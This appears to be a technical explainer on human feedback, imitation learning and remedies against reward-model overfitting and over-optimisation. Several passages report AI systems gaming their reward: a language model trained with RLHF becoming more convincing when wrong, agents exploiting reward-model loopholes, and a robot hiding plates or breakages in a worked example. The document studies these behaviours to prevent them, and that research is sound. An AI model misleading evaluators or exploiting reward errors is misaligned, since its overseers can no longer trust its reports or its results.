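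An owner who suspects that the robot hides breakages could rate clean-looking runs lower. But the right reduction depends on how often the robot hides them, which changes as it learns. If the owner is too suspicious, the robot could earn a higher score by holding every plate up to the camera, which would reassure the owner but waste time.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing. The researchers used the question-answering test QuALITY and the programming test APPS because a program could check the answers to both. They recruited expert evaluators through universities and the freelancing site Upwork, and asked them to judge the model's outputs from before and after the training. They compared how often the outputs were correct with how often the evaluators judged them correct.

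If a model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, but evaluators approved 75 of its answers instead of 60, it would have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The researchers also measured how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, training might have appeared to make the model more misleading just by fixing its obvious mistakes and leaving the subtle ones. The researchers concluded from both tests that training did make the model more misleading. The evaluators were experts, so choosing more skilled people isn't a complete solution.

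Continuing to collect feedback during training helps with some of these problems. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they stopped collecting comparisons, because until then annotators could mark down each new exploit once it became common. This works when the annotator can see that the reward model is wrong. If an exploit fools the annotator, each new answer reinforces it, so the owner of the household robot would do better to put a second camera behind the counter than to answer many more questions.

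## Whether the gain comes from judging or from interaction

Most comparisons of interactive feedback with recorded demonstrations change two things at once. With interactive feedback, people judge the agent's actions instead of demonstrating their own, and the training data comes from situations the policy reaches during training instead of recorded ones. Either change could explain the results.

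### How errors build up in a cloned policy

A cloned policy trains on the situations the demonstrator reached. Suppose it chooses the wrong action in 1% of them. One wrong action might leave the robot holding a plate at an angle that never appears in the recordings. The policy's error rate there may be far higher than 1%, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost over T steps. If the policy π disagrees with the expert π\* in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert reaches, then

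$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and that mistake can cause failures on up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound therefore allows up to 100 extra failures, which means the policy could fail at every step. This bound gives only an order of magnitude. On average, even a policy that never recovered from its first mistake would fail on about 37 of the 100 steps, while one that recovered immediately would fail on one.

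Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to imitate the recordings. That policy then performs the task while the expert names the right action in every situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. In early rounds, the expert may also take control part of the time, because a poor first policy gets into situations that a better one would never meet.

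If ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u is 1, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps costs at most 1 instead of 100.

This improvement depends on mistakes being quick to repair. If the robot puts a plate down crookedly, an expert can straighten it in a step or two, so u is small. If it drops a glass at the start and the whole run counts as a failure, u is close to 100 and the two bounds are nearly the same. DAgger also needs a policy that can imitate the expert well across all the situations collected, and it needs more training rounds as the task gets longer.

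Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. In both games, the expert supplied only actions, so DAgger's advantage over cloning can't come from judging.

### Why cloning can beat the classical bound

The classical bound starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead ask how well a policy will do after cloning a given number of demonstrations with the log-probability loss. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

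$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, J is total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ set to 5%, the cloned policy loses at most 14% of R.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the guarantee. If a run earns 1 for a cleared table and 0 otherwise, the guarantee is the same for 10,000 steps as for 100. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the number of steps, so the possible loss grows in proportion to that number rather than to its square.

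The proof treats each run as a whole. Until the policy and the demonstrator first disagree, they are in the same situation, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever one is acting. A run loses at most R if they disagree and nothing otherwise. The log-probability loss controls the chance of a disagreement because its sum over the steps is the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's choices over the whole run.

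Foster and colleagues checked the result by varying the length of the task. Cloned policies fell no further behind the expert in longer runs on a simulated two-legged robot and on the Atari game Beamrider. The gap did grow with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex policy. The experts were all neural networks with the same architecture as their imitators, so a perfect copy was always possible.

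People are harder to copy. The owner may decide how tightly to hold a plate by its weight, which the robot's camera doesn't show. A policy that sees only the camera image then can't match the owner exactly, and the remaining error may again grow in proportion to the run's length. People also vary in what they do, and if the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length. In the worst case, having the demonstrator correct the learner during training doesn't slow this growth.

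Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method that asks the expert for actions can improve on their guarantee for every problem. This holds even when mistakes are easy to repair. Such methods can still help on particular problems. In one example, the expert's first move follows a pattern too complicated to learn from a reasonable number of demonstrations, but the right second move is simple. Cloning has to learn the first move, whereas a DAgger learner can get it wrong and learn to correct the mistake afterwards.

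In a similar example, the learner receives the expert's estimate of what each action is worth, which is a detailed form of judgment. If it receives these estimates in the situations it reaches itself, it needs only a handful of episodes, however complicated the expert's behaviour. If it gets the same estimates attached to recorded demonstrations, or gets only the expert's actions while it practises, the number of episodes it needs grows with that complexity. Neither judging nor interaction helps here without the other. Foster and colleagues call their examples somewhat contrived, and such estimates carry far more information than a comparison. But the example still shows that there is no general answer to which of the two matters more.

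### Robots whose actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues count disagreements between the cloned policy and the demonstrator in their proof, which makes sense when an agent picks from a list of options, as a game player or a language model does. But the force on a robot's joint can take any value in a range, so a cloned policy practically never matches the demonstrator's choice exactly. For the robot, it matters whether small differences grow. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, an error of 1 millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

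Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run even on tasks that look easy, where the expert behaves smoothly and predictably and disturbances to the system die out by themselves. On some of these tasks, any smooth, predictable imitator will make such errors.

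Imitation is difficult here because the learner doesn't know exactly how the robot responds to its commands. Suppose there are two possible robots, each with its own expert. Each expert's way of correcting a deviation steadies their own robot but would destabilise the other. If the demonstrations don't reveal which robot the learner has, any policy that imitates well on the recorded situations will send one of the two off course.

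The proof covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice. Inferring a reward from the demonstrations therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the robot can also practice.

Some remedies need neither practice nor an evaluator. A policy can choose several actions at once, called a chunk, and carry them out without looking at new observations. This prevents it from reacting to its own small deviations and making them worse, while the system's natural stability damps them. In a simulation of one of their difficult systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations can also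 protect plain cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider data collection as ways around the same limit. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that only watches the expert can always avoid exponential growth in error.

These are worst cases. The two-legged robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but its cloned policies didn't get worse over longer runs. Together, the two sets of results suggest that live correction helps most on physical tasks where small deviations grow and the demonstrations cover only a narrow range of situations. ThriftyDAgger gets that correction from actions alone, by having the robot signal a person to take over when its uncertainty is high.

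### What happens when the judgments stop

Researchers can test what interaction adds to judging by keeping the comparisons but changing when they collect them. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by collecting all the synthetic labels at the beginning of training. An agent trained this way on Pong learned to prolong rallies without scoring. They concluded that feedback generally has to be given throughout reinforcement learning instead of only once.

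The number of labels was the same as in the normal method, and a program answered every question correctly, so neither a shortage of labels nor human error can explain the result. But the behaviour in the clips changed along with the timing. The early clips showed little besides bad play, so a reward model trained on them might learn that missing the ball is bad without learning how to win a point. A fixed set of clips that included skilled play might have done better.

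The experiment with frozen reward models comes closer to testing that. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model had been trained on comparisons of the first agent's behaviour at every stage, from beginner to good player. One might expect the new agent to learn faster than the first, which had to learn while the reward model was still poor.

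The new agent did significantly better on none of the nine games and much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in true score during their normal training, particularly with noisy labels, because new comparisons could lower the predicted reward for such behaviour.

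A second agent explores differently from the first, so a reward model that was accurate for one policy can be wrong for another. The comparisons had covered every level of skill, but not the second agent's mistakes. This is good evidence that fresh judgments matter, at least on games where the reward model has loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse on the other six games, so a finished reward model can sometimes be good enough without further feedback.

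### Practising on old judgments

A learner can also interact with its task without new human feedback. For example, a language model can write new answers and learn from the scores given by a reward model trained on existing human comparisons. Methods such as DPO instead train the language model directly on those comparisons.

In theory, the extra work shouldn't help. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the same comparisons, and the language model can't add to it by writing more text. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two approaches produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The main conditions are that optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and policy can represent the same set of rewards.

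In experiments, the roundabout approach works better. Swamy and colleagues used human comparisons to train models to summarise online posts, starting each method from the same fine-tuned model. For the version with practice, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions used DPO with the same settings, so only the data differed. GPT-4o judged the results, and the version with practice won by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The margin stayed roughly the same when they used smaller fractions of the human data.

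They then tested other explanations for the gap. Longer training wasn't the cause, since both versions took the same number of steps. Practice on nearly three times as many posts barely improved the results, so the amount of new text wasn't responsible either. Practice still improved a DPO-trained policy when a single model wrote all the original summaries and GPT-4o labelled them, so the gain didn't depend on comparisons from a wide variety of models.

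Their preferred explanation is that a rule for recognising good work is often simpler than a rule for producing it, which they relate to the gap in computer science between checking a solution and finding one. In their maze example, learning a reward only requires seeing that routes which reach the goal without going through a wall are better than all others, whereas learning a policy directly requires examples that show which way to turn in every part of the maze. If neural networks learn simple rules from less data, the reward model will become accurate sooner. Practice then searches only among policies that do well under some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

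Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the language model was almost as good at picking the best of many summaries, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity. They also compared reward models that score a whole summary with ones that add up a score for every word, as DPO's implied reward does. The word-by-word models were less accurate on held-out comparisons, despite learning from the same data. A score for a single word has to reflect everything that might sensibly follow it, so learning that score is about as hard as learning what to write.

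The explanation also implies that practice should stop helping when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for summaries of only two words, which took hardly any planning to produce. Practice then improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In another test, they used ROUGE-L as the score, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a summary written by a person. A judge would have to know that person's summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Practice did not improve this score, while a second round of ordinary DPO raised it slightly.

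Both tests came out as predicted, but other explanations are possible. Two words may be too few for any method to show an advantage. A reward model without access to the reference summary may also estimate ROUGE-L poorly, and practising with an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help in any case. All the experiments were on summaries, so the prediction that practice should help even more on long tasks with many steps remains untested.

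The model improved with practice even though the people who compared the summaries never saw it and had no chance to correct it. Some of the advantage usually credited to keeping a person in the loop may therefore come from letting the agent practise on a reward.

That reward need not come from judgments. DITTO and the method of Zeng and colleagues both improved on ordinary fine-tuning by having the model write new answers during training, without anyone judging them. But having the model write its own answers doesn't always help. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of SPIN, which compares demonstrations with the model's own answers, makes the same updates on average as ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, so the model's own answers make no difference on average.

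### Human judgments and automatic checks

Researchers often compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to argue that interaction helps language models generalise. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Chu and colleagues use reasoning tasks that involve images to argue that fine-tuning leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. Swamy and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Setlur and colleagues on the value of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

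Both studies come from research in which a program checks whether an answer is right. The program can score every attempt, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a reward model's guess about behaviour that nobody has judged. People can't score every attempt, and they make mistakes. Success with automatic checks is therefore evidence that practice helps when the score is reliable, but not much evidence that human judgments would work as well.

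The same caution applies to most of the experiments that vary interaction while keeping the form of the signal the same.

| Study | Who or what supplied the signal | What changed | Effect of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, racing game | A person's actions | Whether the expert responds to the learner's own situations | Better driving |
| Christiano and colleagues | A program's comparisons | Whether comparisons continue after the start | Avoided failures such as endless rallies |
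| Ibarz and colleagues | A program's comparisons | Whether comparisons continue for the current agent | Much higher scores on three of nine games |
| Swamy and colleagues, full summaries | People's comparisons | Whether the model practises on a reward model | Win rate 10 to 12 points higher |
| Swamy and colleagues, two-word summaries | GPT-4o's comparisons | Whether the model practises on a reward model | About 1 point at most |
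| Swamy and colleagues, ROUGE-L | An automatic score | Whether the model practises on a reward model | None |

Both experiments on fresh judgments used a program with access to the true score, so the agent could not use a loophole to get a better judgment than it deserved. Fresh human judgments may protect less well against loopholes. The only rows with human signals are for a racing game, where people supplied actions, and summaries, where nobody gave new judgments. None of these experiments tests whether people's judgments are more useful than their actions when both respond to the agent's current behaviour.

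### Separating the two factors

Finding out whether the gain comes from judging or from interaction would take an experiment with at least four groups of people, all teaching the same task to robots that start from the same cloned policy. Two groups would name the right actions, and the other two would compare clips. In each pair, one group would respond to the robot they were teaching, and the other to recordings of a different robot's training. The recordings should run from that robot's first attempts to its last, so that both groups see poor and skilled behavior. This would avoid the weakness of the 2017 test, where the early clips showed only poor play.

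All four robots would also need the same amount of practice. Robots that only cloned the named actions would get none, so a fair test would infer a reward from those actions too and let the robots practise using that reward. Everyone would teach for the same number of hours.

Suppose the robots then succeeded at these rates:

| | Recordings of another robot | The robot being taught |
|---|---|---|
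| People name the right actions | 50% | 65% |
| People compare clips | 55% | 85% |

Having people respond to the robot's own behaviour instead of recordings would add 15 percentage points when they give actions and 30 when they give comparisons. Having them judge instead of giving actions would add 5 points with recordings and 20 with live behaviour. The total gain from the top left group to the bottom right would be 35 points, with 5 from judging alone, 15 from interaction alone and 15 from combining them. Researchers who tested only those two groups could not separate these effects and might credit the whole gain to judging.

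The answer may differ between tasks, so the experiment should include some mistakes the robot can repair and some it can't. If DAgger's bound is a good guide, live corrections should help a robot that puts plates down crookedly much more than one that drops glasses.

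## How behavioural cloning limits overfitting

A network overfits when it learns coincidences in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose the owner of the household robot records a few demonstrations, trains a cloned policy on them, and then improves that policy with comparisons. This process can overfit in three ways.

The reward model can fit a few labels too closely. If the kitchen light happened to be on in most of the clips the owner preferred, it may learn to reward a lit kitchen.

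The policy can exploit the reward model's errors, resulting in reward over-optimisation. Even a reward model that learned correctly from every clip will be wrong about some behaviour that none of the clips showed, and reinforcement learning trains the policy towards whatever scores highest.

The cloned policy can memorise the demonstrations. If a blue vase stood beside the sink in every recording, the robot may learn to head for the vase and then fail when the owner moves it.

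Researchers have used cloning and demonstrations against overfitting in several ways:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling demonstrations as preferred | The reward model's data | Fitting a few labels too closely |
| Cloning as an extra task for the reward model | The reward model's loss | Fitting a few labels too closely |
| Starting from the cloned policy | Where reinforcement learning begins | Exploitation, early in training |
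| Imitation loss during reinforcement learning | The policy's loss | Exploitation |
| KL penalty | The reward that the policy receives | Exploitation |
| Mixing in earlier training data | The policy's data | Loss of earlier skills, and indirectly exploitation |

None of these remedies stops the cloned policy from memorising its demonstrations, because they all take the demonstrations as given.

### Helping the reward model

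A reward model may have very little data to learn from. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the reward model trained on 50,000 batches of 16 pairs before the main loop began, drawn from only 500 human or synthetic labels. It therefore trained on each label at least 1,600 times on average, so it had ample opportunity to memorise them.

Most of their precautions against overfitting did not involve demonstrations. They held back about 37% of the labels and checked the reward model against them. If the model's loss on the held-back labels was more than 50% higher than on the training labels, the algorithm increased a penalty on large network weights. If the difference was below 10%, it relaxed the penalty. They also added noise to the images and penalised large predicted rewards, which kept predictions close to zero unless the labels strongly supported larger ones.

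Mistakes in the labels make memorising more harmful. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that reward models based on the Bradley-Terry formula get worse once more than 10% of labels are wrong. That is the top of the error range Ibarz and colleagues estimated for their contractors. The paper's proposed method scores behaviour by its similarity to the whole set of preferred trajectories instead of fitting each pair. Agents trained this way performed steadily with up to 20% of labels wrong, while other methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on some datasets.

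Demonstrations can supply more labels without extra work from annotators. Ibarz and colleagues automatically ranked the tester's play above the cloned policy's, which tripled the number of labels at the start and gave the reward model examples of good play that the agent couldn't yet produce. But as with the NotYourRL team's automatic rankings in Minecraft, a reward model could fit these labels just by recognising human play. Ibarz and colleagues also asked annotators to compare two clips of the tester's play, which would have shown what makes one good clip better than another, but this didn't change performance.

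The DeepMind team behind *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used cloning as an extra task. Their reward model had the same structure as their agent, including the part that chooses actions, and it started as a copy of the cloned agent. It then trained on three losses with equal weights:

$$L = L_{\text{marks}} + L_{\text{cloning}} + L_{\text{matching}}$$

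The first task is to fit the raters' marks, the second is to predict what people did in the recordings, and the third is to identify whether an image and a piece of text come from the same episode. The team reports that the reward model benefited from the second and third tasks but gives no scores for a reward model trained without them. These tasks may have helped because the network has to represent where the duck is and what the setter asked for in order to predict a person's next action, and coincidences such as the lighting don't help with that.

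The team also created artificial mistakes in about a third of the episodes, by either swapping the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replacing what the agent had said. An agent that neatly fetches a duck when told to fetch a banana should get a low score, so these examples made the reward model less likely to give high scores to behaviour that merely looked competent.

Ibarz and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Training became unstable when they shared weights between the policy and the reward model, or copied them from one to the other. This may be because both networks kept changing throughout training, whereas the DeepMind team finished training the reward model before using it.

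### Keeping the policy close to the demonstrator

Starting reinforcement learning from the cloned policy makes the robot less likely to exploit errors in the reward model at first, because it seldom tries anything the demonstrator rarely did. With enough practice, it will still find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so preventing exploitation requires a safeguard that stays in place throughout training.

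One option is to keep imitating. The agents of Ibarz and colleagues minimised

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{reward}}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q)$$

where Q is the network's estimate of how much reward will follow each action. The first term fits these estimates to the learned reward, and the last discourages large weights. The middle term, J_E, applies only to the tester's recordings. It pushes the estimate for the tester's action above the estimate for every other action by a margin of 1, and its weight λ₂ was also 1.

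This margin is large compared with the reward. The researchers scaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, so with their discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 1 corresponds to about 22 consecutive steps with rewards one standard deviation above average. In situations like those in the recordings, the agent would abandon the tester's choice only if the learned reward strongly favoured another action.

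The DeepMind team drew half of each training batch from recordings of people and half from the agent's own practice. For movement, the cloning loss had a weight of 1 and the reinforcement learning loss 0.5. For language, the weights were 5 and 0.1. The losses are on different scales, so these weights don't show exactly how much each one influenced the agent, but the team clearly kept the agent's language much closer to the recordings than its movement. That may be one reason feedback improved the agent's handling of objects more than its answers to questions.

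A KL penalty is another way to keep the policy close. The policy is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}})$$

where r is the learned reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each time the policy takes an action, the penalty costs it β times the logarithm of how much more likely it is to take that action than the cloned policy would be. An action that has become twice as likely costs 0.69β.

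An imitation loss compares the policy with the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator met, while a KL penalty compares it with the cloned policy in situations the policy reaches itself. The penalty can therefore apply in situations the demonstrator never met, such as a floor covered in broken glass, but the cloned policy may be a poor guide there. When the DeepMind team added a KL penalty to their imitation loss, they found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed it, with a weight of 0.001.

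OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a language model trained to follow instructions, used several of these remedies. Its developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of the model's answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model on that reward, with a KL penalty. During this last stage, they also mixed in text from GPT-3's original training, so the model maximised

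$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{original text}}[\log \pi]$$

The last term is the cloning objective on the original text. It was added because reinforcement learning had damaged skills that standard language tests measure. Most of this text doesn't demonstrate how to follow instructions, so the term protects general ability more than it prevents the model from exploiting the reward.

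### A worked example of the KL penalty

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use as the starting point for their own method:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

It multiplies each of the cloned policy's probabilities by e^(r/β), then divides by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.

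Suppose the household robot can carry one dirty plate to the sink, carry two, or hide the plates behind the counter. The cloned policy chooses these actions with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The actions are worth 1, 2 and 0 to the owner. The reward model is right about the first two but gives hiding the plates a reward of 5.

When β is 1, the three probabilities become 0.60 × e¹ = 1.63, 0.39 × e² = 2.88 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 before the division. They add up to 6.00, so the robot now hides the plates about a quarter of the time. The table shows the results for other values of β.

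| Penalty | Carries one | Carries two | Hides them | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy unchanged | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| β = 2 | 45.6% | 48.8% | 5.6% | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| β = 1 | 27.2% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 0 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. The designer normally sees only the learned reward, so removing the penalty altogether looks best. Choosing a good β requires an independent check on the robot, such as new judgments from the owner.

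Even the best β raises the true reward only to about 1.43. A robot that always carried two plates would score 2, so the penalty allows less than a tenth of the possible improvement. The reward model correctly scores carrying two plates above carrying one, but the robot can't fully act on this without also acting on the model's error about hiding plates.

### How over-optimisation grows with distance

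Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People would have had to judge an enormous number of answers, so the researchers used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. It labelled the data for training a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score, both by reinforcement learning and by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, and recorded how the gold score changed.

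For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{initial}})}$$

Here R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence and measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero shows that R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far. A policy will therefore have lost everything it gained when its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

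The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so the researchers could predict the gold score a policy would reach. Larger policies performed better overall but gained less from optimisation. They over-optimised about as much as smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, training with a KL penalty gave a policy a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in its gold score. In an online discussion titled *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader quotes a caption saying that the penalty's effect on the gold score is equivalent to stopping training early. The reader asked whether this had been quantified, because it was hard to judge from the graphs. If Gao and colleagues are right, a KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy but doesn't move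 it in a better direction.

Methods without a separate reward model over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The same formula fitted the results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Small models, and models that had to stay close to the original, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

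Practitioners would most like to know how far a policy can safely move given the number of comparisons they have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect. Later researchers have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its training data can support.

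### A proof that imitation can be a safeguard

Liu and colleagues proved in 2024 that an imitation loss can protect against over-optimisation. They start from a pessimistic way of choosing a policy. Many reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well, so the policy should do well even under an unfavourable one:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ L_{\text{comparisons}}(r) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(a) - r(a_{\text{base}}) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \Big\}$$

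An imaginary opponent chooses the reward model r to fit the comparisons, which keeps the first term low, and to give the policy's answers a low reward compared with a baseline's answers. The number η sets the relative weight of the second aim.

If the comparisons cover a behaviour well, the opponent can't lower that behaviour's reward without fitting them worse. But it can lower the reward for behaviour they don't cover without worsening the fit, so the policy gains nothing by moving towards such behaviour.

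Searching over every possible reward model would be impractical for a language model. But under certain conditions, the order of the two steps can be reversed, and the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then reduces the whole problem to one loss:

$$L(\pi) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a_{\text{base}})\big]$$

The second term is the behavioural cloning loss on the baseline's answers. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used the preferred answers from the comparisons as the baseline, so they didn't need to collect separate demonstrations.

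They illustrate the effect with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The original model gives them with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only comparison in the training data ranks A above B. A model trained with DPO can minimise its loss by never giving B, however often it gives C. It might therefore give A half the time and C the other half, which lowers the average true reward from 0.675 to 0.5. The imitation loss rules this out because it is lowest when the model always gives A.

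DPO already includes a KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues argue that it isn't enough. Adjusting β only scales the update from each comparison, while the imitation loss also changes the update's direction.

They then bound how much worse their policy can be than any other policy π that one might want to match. With N comparisons, the shortfall in average true reward is, with high probability, at most

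$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

C measures how poorly the comparisons cover π, R is the largest possible reward, and ι grows slowly with the variety of reward models considered. The comparisons need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, not every bad answer the model might find. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

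However, the limit is very loose. With C and ι set to 1 and the KL term ignored, it falls below the largest possible reward after about 290 comparisons if R is 1, but only after about 30 million if R is 5. The result explains why imitation should help, but a designer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect. The guarantee also applies to the single loss only if the set of reward models meets mathematical conditions that hold for simple linear models, for example, but may not hold for a large neural network.

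Liu and colleagues tested the combined loss, which they call RPO, on two language models with around 7 billion parameters each.

| Measure | First model, DPO | First model, RPO | Second model, DPO | Second model, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the original model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 wins, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

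In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split.

The researchers also show that DPO steadily lowers the probability of the preferred answers during training, which they treat as a sign of over-optimisation, and that RPO largely prevents this decline. RPO's extra term directly raises the probability of those answers, so the result shows that the loss works as designed, but the judgments of quality are better evidence that RPO helps.

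### Protecting the reward model and the policy together

A remedy for exploitation doesn't stop the reward model from overfitting, so remedies for the two problems should work best together. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STAR* on simulated robots, using synthetic labels. Their method doesn't use demonstrations, but their tests show what each kind of remedy contributes.

For the reward model, they soften the labels. With ordinary training, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two summed rewards grows, so the model is always encouraged to be more confident. STAR instead treats a clear preference as having a probability of 1 − ε. The best gap is then

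$$\log \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

With ε equal to 0.1, this gap is about 2.2, and widening it to 5 raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.51. By contrast, the loss still falls slightly as the gap grows with the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

STAR penalises the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy built from the agent's past experience. It estimates the value of actions cautiously, using only those the agent has already tried. The reference policy then gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. Unlike a cloned policy, this reference can improve with the agent. But it still relies on the learned reward, so if the agent has already found a way to exploit the reward model, the reference may give high probability to the actions that do so.

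| Task | Labels | Both protections | Softened labels only | Policy penalty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running (score) | 100 | 713.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 491.5 |
| Opening a window (success) | 100 | 65.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (success) | 4,000 | 81.2% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 41.6% |

Each protection helped on its own in all three tasks, and the two together always worked better than either one. The policy penalty helped more than the softened labels on every task. On the running task, STAR overestimated future reward by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods. The best ε was smaller on tasks with more labels, as one would expect if the reward model overfits less when it has more data. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) presents an earlier method, SEER, that also combined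 softened labels with a policy penalty, and attributes SEER's efficiency to both.

Bai and colleagues also used human answers to teach four new skills with 50 comparisons each, including a backflip by the one-legged robot. The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, but Bai and colleagues show their new skills in videos instead of reporting scores, so it isn't clear that the two backflips are equally good.

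### Where the anchor fails

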